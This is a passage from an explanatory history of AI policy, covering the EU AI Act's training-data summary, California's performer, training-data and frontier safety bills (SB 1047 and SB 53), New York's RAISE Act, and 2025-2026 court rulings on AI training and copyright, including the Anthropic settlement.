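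A novelist could learn something from a summary limited to copyrighted works, but a researcher looking for racial bias, medical records or instructions for making toxins would also need to know about the rest of the data. Creative Commons also thought the 2019 directive already struck the right balance between rightsholders and everyone else. It feared that a requirement to list every item would be impractical and that only large companies could afford to comply.

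The final wording met two of its concerns. The summary now covers all content used for training. Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* considers this change a clear improvement because developers no longer have to sort protected works from unprotected ones. Developers also do not have to list every work. *Recital 107* suggests naming the main data collections and describing other sources in a narrative.

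Under that recital, the summary is nevertheless meant to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders," enforce their rights, which is still mainly a property purpose. An author may learn from the summary that a developer used a large web archive, but not whether the archive included her novel. A safety researcher learns even less about what the model can do. Regulators have the technical documentation and the Article 55 evaluations for that, but these remain confidential.

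### What workers got

Unions gained much less than authors did. The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have required employers to consult workers' representatives, "with a view to reaching an agreement," before using a high-risk AI system at work, such as software that evaluates staff. Under Article 26 of the final Act, employers only have to inform the representatives and the affected workers, unless national law gives workers more rights.

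Neither version would have helped a translator whose publisher switched to a chatbot, because translation is not a high-risk use. Articles 53 and 55 do not mention jobs or pay.

The unions probably got a weaker result because of who would have borne the cost. The copyright duties fell on a small number of developers, most of them American, while a duty to seek agreement would have fallen on every employer in Europe that used a high-risk system. A lack of existing law does not explain the difference, since the unions' clause referred to a 2002 directive on consulting employees, much as the authors' clause relied on the 2019 copyright directive.

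### Did the authors help save the risk rules?

The authors defended the October package, and a smaller version of its risk rules survived. That alone is weak evidence that their defense made a difference, because the rules could have survived for several other reasons.

The Council had put general-purpose AI into the law by December 2022, and Parliament's stricter version followed the success of ChatGPT. At most, the authors helped to keep rules that others had proposed.

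The governments were also short of time. Parliament was due to break up for the June 2024 elections, and its negotiators would not accept a law that left out foundation models. France, Germany and Italy said they wanted an AI Act, so they had to concede something. After President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 on safety tests, they also found it harder to argue that Europe would be acting alone.

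The compromise fits the governments' industrial interests better than it fits the writers' letter. Its threshold of 10^25 operations covered OpenAI but, at least at first, not Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The compromise also dropped the independent auditors in the October package. If the writers had been the main influence on Paris and Berlin, there would have been little reason to bring the risk rules back in a form that suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha so well.

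There is better evidence that authors and their allies protected their own clauses. Mistral's lobbying got it out of the risk duties for the time being, but not out of the copyright duties, which bind even open-source developers. Mistral cared about those duties, since Mensch said after the deal that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed the training-data summary too, yet the final version covered more models and more data than Parliament had proposed. The governments may have given way partly because these duties were cheap to meet. A summary costs far less than an outside audit, and developers already had to respect opt-outs under the 2019 directive.

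The authors probably contributed little to the risk rules. They brought a large and respected profession into the protest against the block two weeks before the scientists' letters. Because the trilogues were secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a minister took notice, or whether negotiators offered stronger copyright duties in exchange for weaker risk duties.

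## State legislatures choose between performers' bills and frontier safety bills, 2024 to 2025

European lawmakers addressed copyright and catastrophic risk in one statute, but California's legislators voted on them separately. In the summer of 2024 they passed two bills on digital replicas of performers, a third on disclosing training data, and a fourth, SB 1047, on catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed the first three and vetoed SB 1047.

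The outcomes of these four bills are weak evidence that property bills pass and safety bills fail. The bills also differed in what they would cost, who would have to comply and who opposed them, and a narrower safety bill became law the following year.

### Digital replicas

AB 2602 covers contract clauses that let a company use a performer's digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. No agency enforces this rule, so a voice actor who signed away her voice for any purpose, without a lawyer or union, has to object herself, in court if necessary.

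AB 1836 protects dead performers with what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule. A producer needs the consent of the performer's estate before putting a replica in a film, recording or similar work, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. The estate can sue for its losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, sponsored both AB 1836 and AB 2602. One of its vice presidents told a Senate committee that people should be free to die without becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet," and the committee approved AB 1836 by 11 votes to none, according to the union. The full Senate passed AB 2602 by 37 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The Recording Academy also supported the bills. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, first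 opposed them and then became neutral, according to Deadline's *Lawmakers Await Gavin Newsom's Signature on AI Legislation*.

The studios had little left to oppose, because their 2023 contract with the actors already required consent and a specific description of each use. AB 2602 mainly extended similar terms to performers and employers outside the contract. Tennessee had also passed a law against AI imitations of voices, the ELVIS Act, in March 2024. Newsom signed the two California bills at the union's headquarters on September 17 and said they would strengthen protections for workers while letting the industry thrive.

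### Training data

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it. It does not require them to get permission to use the data or to pay for it. The law does not name an enforcer or set its own penalty, so enforcement probably depends on California's general statute against unfair business practices.

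In *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*, the National Association of Voice Actors asked Newsom to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047. He signed AB 2013 on September 28, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 a few days before it took effect in January 2026, arguing that compulsory disclosure takes its trade secrets, which are also a form of property.

### What SB 1047 would have required

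State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

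A developer would have had duties at three stages:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so.
3. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

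The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation or award damages. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the computation threshold and rules for auditors.

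Of the four bills, only SB 1047 could have kept a dangerous model off the market. It passed the Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. At least two Republicans voted for it in the Assembly, The American Prospect reported.

### Why actors supported it

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September 2024 asking him to sign SB 1047, which the union called "a measured first step" toward protecting its members and the public. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the letter described the bill's safeguards against biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. But the union's own evidence of danger was deepfake pornography of its members and theft of their likenesses. SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about either, because neither causes mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

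Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, had campaigned against deepfakes and told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. She also argued that the disasters experts warned of would disproportionately harm women and other vulnerable groups.

A week after Newsom signed the replica bills, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures urged him to sign SB 1047 as well. They included Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and Shonda Rhimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom ...* (2024). They thanked him for the replica laws but wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone," The Verge reported. Because the replica bills were already law, they could not have been backing SB 1047 in exchange for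 them.

Some of the signers had closer ties to AI safety than most actors. Joseph Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board and voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the supporters' side, calls him a consistent ally. But labor support extended well beyond Hollywood. The sponsors' list in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* includes unions of service, food and iron workers, and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

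### The campaign against SB 1047

OpenAI, Google and Meta each wrote to oppose the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI suggested companies would leave California and said Congress should regulate AI instead. Wiener replied that leaving would not help because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians. Eight members of Congress asked for a veto. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed," and the trade association CCIA (2024) quoted her in a joint letter with other business groups.

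Other trade groups objected to particular duties. SIIA and CTA's *SB 1047 Veto Letter* (2024) argued that developers would have to foresee and prevent every possible misuse of their models. That overstates the bill, which required "reasonable care" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The argument was stronger for companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights, because they would have had to assess in advance how strangers might modify a model. The shutdown duty, however, covered only copies they still controlled. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that some mandates went further than the EU's AI Act.

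Venture capitalists were more hostile to the bill than most developers were. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator led the campaign against it, according to The Verge. Three of the largest AI companies were lobbying against the bill even as many opponents called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the industry's largest companies.

That charge fits Anthropic better. The company objected to an early version of Wiener's bill that would have let the attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster occurred. After Wiener amended the bill in response, Anthropic told Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs." Anthropic therefore helped weaken a rule that would have bound it. It is harder to say whether the changes would have left the public with a worse law, since the original version might have passed with less support or not at all.

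More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters more than three to one, according to a Senate tally in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Opponents also hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

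How much the technology industry spent on SB 1047 is unknown. *Tech Friday* (2024) found that the industry had reported spending millions of dollars on lobbying in the 2024 session, but across many bills. Government Technology's *How Big Tech Won Big Against Regulation in California This Year* gives much larger figures for 2024 from the nonprofit OpenSecrets, with $57 million for internet companies and $125 million for electronics companies. *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (Kimelman, 2026) puts spending by AI and cryptocurrency giants at $39 million in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenSecrets figures because the two counts cover different companies and may cover different kinds of spending.

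### Newsom's reasons

Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that the decision might depend on "who the last person on the call was." In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he made two main objections. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they were used for basic tasks, regardless of whether the setting was risky.

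Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

The burden on developers seems to have mattered more to Newsom than the method of choosing which models to cover. He had objected that the earlier bill could miss dangerous small models, a problem that would require a wider scope to fix. But the safety bill he signed a year later kept the same computation threshold and imposed most of its duties only on companies with large revenues. It was also much less demanding than the earlier bill.

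### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier models from a working group whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. Wiener used some of these recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026.

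The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

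| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, from companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Release allowed, with published assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
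| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the threshold | State agency, with the new board's approval | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

Smaller developers of frontier models have only basic disclosure and incident-reporting duties under SB 53.

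Legislators removed several of the stricter provisions from SB 53 during 2025. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, covered companies with revenue above $100 million and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The earlier draft also protected contractors, such as outside testers, who reported dangers, while the final version protects only certain employees.

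SB 53 also defined reportable incidents more narrowly than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, which could happen months after the weights are stolen.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few respects. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A company may use a model internally long before release, so the state can learn about risks that a public report would miss. The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own published framework, even if nobody has been hurt. This makes some of the voluntary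 promises that Yew and Judge criticized legally binding. But the state sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a developer can satisfy the law with a weak one.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by abandoning them. If so, the law changed little when it took effect, and its main benefit is to make those practices harder to drop. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it, and OpenAI welcomed the chance to align state rules with federal ones.

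The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet still wanted amendments. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size for the same reason. The three groups also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

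The labor federation, the service employees and the iron workers supported SB 53, but SAG-AFTRA is not on the committee's list of supporters. In 2025 it was sponsoring AB 412, a bill on copyright and training data (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported that the union also welcomed SB 683, another law protecting performers' likenesses, which Newsom signed that October. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 did not become a lasting commitment to lobby for safety rules, though the union had not turned against them.

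### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required them to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California committee's comparison.

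Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. She signed only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended act applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law while calling for federal legislation.

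Legislators in California and New York were willing to regulate frontier models before release, but the governors were not. The final laws kept a duty to disclose. New York also added a specialized office, which California had rejected along with the Board of Frontier Models.

### Did the framing decide which bills passed?

Newsom and California's legislators approved and rejected bills under every framing:

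| Purpose | Became law | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Property | AB 1836, AB 2013 | Payment for news, 2024; AB 412 stalled in 2025 |
| Labor | AB 2602 | Human drivers in autonomous trucks, 2024; SB 7, 2025 |
| Child safety on social media | Limits on addictive feeds, 2024 | Larger penalties for harm to children, 2024 |
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | SB 1047 |

AB 2602 could also go in the property row, since it concerns the use of a person's voice and appearance.

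The news bill is the clearest exception to the idea that property bills pass. It would have made Google pay publishers for using their journalism, but a deal Newsom brokered between legislators and the company killed it, Government Technology reported. AB 2013, by contrast, requires no payments. The bill on harm to children had won unanimous votes. A Senate committee then lowered its fines and made violations harder to prove, changes that closely followed Meta's recommendations, and its author withdrew it.

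Some labor bills also failed. California's SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers when they used software to help make decisions about hiring, pay or discipline, and would have barred them from relying on software alone to fire someone. The state's labor commissioner would have enforced it. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led a large business coalition against it. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover any business using even harmless tools and that state agencies were already writing rules on the subject. He had also twice vetoed bills backed by the Teamsters union that would have required human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks.

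AB 2602 and SB 7 were both meant to protect workers from employers' use of AI. AB 2602 affected a limited set of contracts, and the largest employers had already accepted similar terms, while SB 7 would have affected employers throughout the state. European unions had faced the same difficulty with the AI Act.

Cost and opposition therefore predict these results better than framing does, though the three are connected. People with a recognizable injury support bills about replicas, while supporters of bills about catastrophic risk have to rely on forecasts. Newsom's preference for "known risks" suggests this difference mattered to him. But a training-data summary costs a developer much less than an annual audit and a possible ban on release, so it is unclear from these bills how he would have treated a property bill as demanding as SB 1047.

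### Evidence from other states

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, before Democrats and Republicans had settled positions on AI. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about methods, with 67 percent of Democrats preferring formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted replied, none of them from California.

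They also followed four AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. A bill in Idaho's House first required proof that software for assessing criminal defendants was free of racial bias. Opponents disputed both the problem and the remedy, so the bill's sponsor dropped the requirement and kept only public access to information about how the software worked. The amended bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law on AI in job interviews passed with support from both parties because it required only notice and consent. When legislators tried to add reporting on applicants' race in 2021, some Republicans opposed the change.

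California's replacement of SB 1047 with SB 53 resembles Idaho's retreat to disclosure, but the conflict was not mainly between parties. Democrats wrote SB 1047, Democrats in Congress campaigned against it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases better explain how legislators reach a compromise than why a governor rejects one.

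Their most useful finding for California is that industries threatened by AI often have better connections in a state capital than new AI companies do. Idaho's bail insurers stood to lose business if judges used the software to release more defendants, and their trade association helped draft the law that restricted it. Hollywood's unions had the same advantage with the replica bills, and the studios, which had already settled with them, did not oppose the bills. With SB 1047, the unions were asking for restraints on companies that had made no such settlement and had by then hired their own lobbyists.

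## Courts rule on training data and authors are paid, 2025 to 2026

California's AB 2013 required developers to describe their training data but left the courts to decide whether they owed anything for using it. In 2025, three American trial judges ruled on whether copying works to train AI is fair use, and each gave a different answer. One ruled for Anthropic on training but against it on piracy, and the company then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion.

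### Ross Intelligence and the headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions that lawyers pay to search. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from decisions. To train it, Ross had a contractor write about 25,000 memos, each of which posed a question and graded four to six passages by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

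Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed the next year because of the cost of the case. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not fair use. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that he found two of the four fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount used, favored Ross, while purpose and market effect favored Thomson Reuters.

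The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the result on September 29, 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. In weighing the purpose of Ross's use, the court mainly considered whether it was "transformative," meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The court replied that Westlaw used headnotes to help people find the law and that Ross had used them to build a product for the same purpose.

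The second factor slightly favored Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Ross argued that it had used very little, only 0.08 percent of the headnotes. The court considered even that unnecessary, because Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court decisions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it said. The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

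Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross also told the court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, citing Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. The court nevertheless treated the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case."

Ross's software only retrieved existing text, so the ruling does not settle whether chatbots may train on copyrighted works. Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) criticizes Bibas for limiting his decision to non-generative AI without explaining why the difference mattered. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the rightsholders' view that the reasoning will apply to generative AI too. It would apply more easily to a chatbot that answers the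 questions people used to take to a newspaper than to one that writes software after training on novels.

### Anthropic's two libraries

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought printed books in bulk, most of them secondhand, taken them apart and scanned them. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a permanent digital library and copied books from that library to train Claude. The authors did not allege that Claude had reproduced their writing for users.

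In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court for Northern California, ruled on each use separately. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarizes his decision:

- **Training** was fair use. Alsup compared the model to an aspiring writer who reads and memorizes many books in order to write something new. Copying whole books was reasonable because training requires large quantities of good text.
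- **Scanning purchased books** was fair use. Each digital file replaced a paper copy, and Anthropic gave the files to nobody else.
- **Keeping pirated books** was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on them or bought legitimate copies. Alsup thought that letting a company steal books it could have bought would destroy the market for them.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI copyright cases, quotes Alsup calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even when a company trains on the copies immediately and then discards them. He did not decide the case on that ground, since Anthropic had kept its copies.

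### Why a second judge disagreed about market harm

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the Northern District of California, ruled for Meta but rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria's opinion, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), describes how Meta first tried to license books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but publishers often did not own the right to license books for AI, some ignored Meta, and only one quoted a price. In the spring of 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to use a pirated library instead.

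Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative and that copying whole books was reasonable for that purpose. He disagreed about piracy, holding that a download must be judged by what the company meant to do with it. But his main disagreement was about the market, which he considered the most important factor. He discussed three ways training might harm it.

The first argument was that Llama might reproduce the books. Neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. The second argument was that the authors had lost licensing fees. Chhabria rejected this as circular. An owner always loses the fee for the disputed use, so counting it would decide every case for the owner. Alsup had also refused to count lost fees.

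The third, which Chhabria called market dilution, was that a model might flood the market with books that don't copy anyone's sentences but compete for the same readers. Alsup had dismissed this, saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing works. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person using a model can generate countless works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take to write them.

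Even under Chhabria's theory, only the additional competition that results from training on copyrighted books counts. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright novels would cut romance writers' sales by 20 percent, and one trained on copyrighted novels would cut them by 25 percent, the copying is responsible for the extra five percentage points. A plaintiff would need evidence of that difference.

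The thirteen authors had almost no evidence of dilution. They had not mentioned it in their complaint, and Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria therefore had to rule for Meta, though he expected authors with better evidence to win often. Famous writers may have been the wrong plaintiffs for this theory, since he thought AI books would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

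| Factor | Ross (on appeal) | Anthropic, training | Anthropic, pirated library | Meta, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Amount used | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
| Market effect | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Fair use? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

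The Authors Guild welcomed Chhabria's answer to the schoolchildren analogy. The Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favor wide access to knowledge, was more skeptical. Its *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) argues that AI has so far tended to enhance human writing and research rather than replace them.

Chhabria was right that a class of schoolchildren is a poor comparison for a machine that can write a million books. But his theory would give copyright a new function by allowing lawsuits over competition from machines. Only people who own copyrights in the training data could bring them, which would include novelists but not screenwriters whose studios own their scripts.

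No appeals court has chosen between the two judges' rulings. Anthropic's settlement ended its case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. Chhabria left open one claim against Meta, that the company had uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

### Does a model contain copies?

Britain and the EU have no general fair use defense. In two November 2025 rulings, courts there considered whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on.

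Getty Images had sued Stability AI in London as well as in the United States. During the London trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. It relied instead on a British rule against importing an "infringing copy." Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy because it does not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over watermarks that early versions had reproduced. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

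A week later a court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, showed that simple prompts made the chatbot reproduce the lyrics of nine songs almost word for word. The court held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that memorizing them was copying. The EU's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it allows copying for analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose how it had used them. OpenAI could still appeal. In July 2026 GEMA won a similar ruling against Suno, which makes a music generator.

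The two courts had different evidence as well as different laws. Stable Diffusion's model file is far too small to hold most of its training pictures, while anyone could read the lyrics that ChatGPT produced.

In Hungary, the news publisher Like Company sued Google after Google's chatbot summarized an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU broader questions: whether such an answer communicates the article to the public, whether training reproduces the article, and whether the mining exception covers that reproduction. The Court of Justice's answers to such questions guide courts in every member state, unlike a ruling from Munich.

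### The New York Times case in late 2026

In September 2026 the New York Times, the Authors Guild, OpenAI, Microsoft and the other parties to a dozen combined lawsuits asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to rule on fair use without a trial. He was still considering it in mid-November.

The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, statutory damages would be $8.1 billion. The total could be much lower, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and OpenAI could argue that a day's newspaper is a compilation.

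OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations that the company had to hand over in the dispute about chat logs. He found 24 outputs that repeated articles word for word, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The finding weakens the claim that people use ChatGPT to read the Times for free. It has little bearing on market dilution, which does not depend on copied sentences. Chhabria had suggested that news was especially vulnerable to such dilution. The publishers also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles while it answers. They deny that they implicitly permitted this, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

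Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) sorts many of them by side. Publishers, record labels and entertainment unions back the plaintiffs. Technology trade groups back OpenAI and Microsoft, but so do library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The Justice Department also sided with the companies, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

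### How the $1.5 billion was divided

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial in December 2025 over the pirated library. The class covered about 482,000 books. Statutory damages would have ranged from about $360 million, at the minimum of $750 per book, to about $72 billion, at the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 per book, about four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum.

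Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Some authors had objected that it was too small, overpaid the lawyers or wrongly left out some copyright owners. She found that those who called it too small had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. She awarded the lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books by then, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

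After the lawyers' fees, about $2,900 remains for each book, before other costs and interest. For most trade and university press books, the author and publisher split this equally by default, which leaves the author about $1,450. Self-published authors keep the whole amount, and shares for textbooks depend on the contract. Claimants to the same book can agree on different shares through a website. In October the two sides told the court they expected to send the first payments in the week of November 23, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

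Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, except where a court requires it to preserve evidence. It does not have to destroy or retrain any model. The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of these books, but not over anything Claude writes. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

The settlement therefore helped a limited group. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, and the class covered about 7 percent of that number. Duplicates explain part of the gap, but the class also excluded books whose owners had not registered them with the Copyright Office in time. Many foreign authors never register, because their own countries do not require it.

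Anthropic also benefited from the settlement, which removed a threat to the company's survival and left in place a ruling that training is fair use. When the judge approved the deal, the company's lawyer pointed out that the ruling still stood. In September 2025, the month Alsup gave preliminary approval, Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors, more than eight times what it had agreed to pay.

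Under Alsup's reasoning, developers also have a much cheaper way to acquire books. A developer can buy a used paperback for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without paying the author, who earns no royalty on the secondhand sale either. The $3,100 was compensation for piracy, so later developers don't have to pay it to train on books they buy. If buying and scanning costs $10 per book, a library of seven million books costs $70 million, less than a twentieth of the settlement.

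### The copyright trap

The Canadian legal scholar Carys Craig thinks creators are mistaken to look to copyright for help, a mistake she calls the "copyright trap". She describes three kinds of reasoning that lead to it. People assume that if something has value, somebody must have a property right in it, and that copying without permission is wrong in itself. They also invoke the starving artist to justify rights that mostly belong to companies. Craig argues that stronger copyright would satisfy a few powerful owners, harm the more vulnerable people who hope to benefit, and be almost impossible to undo.

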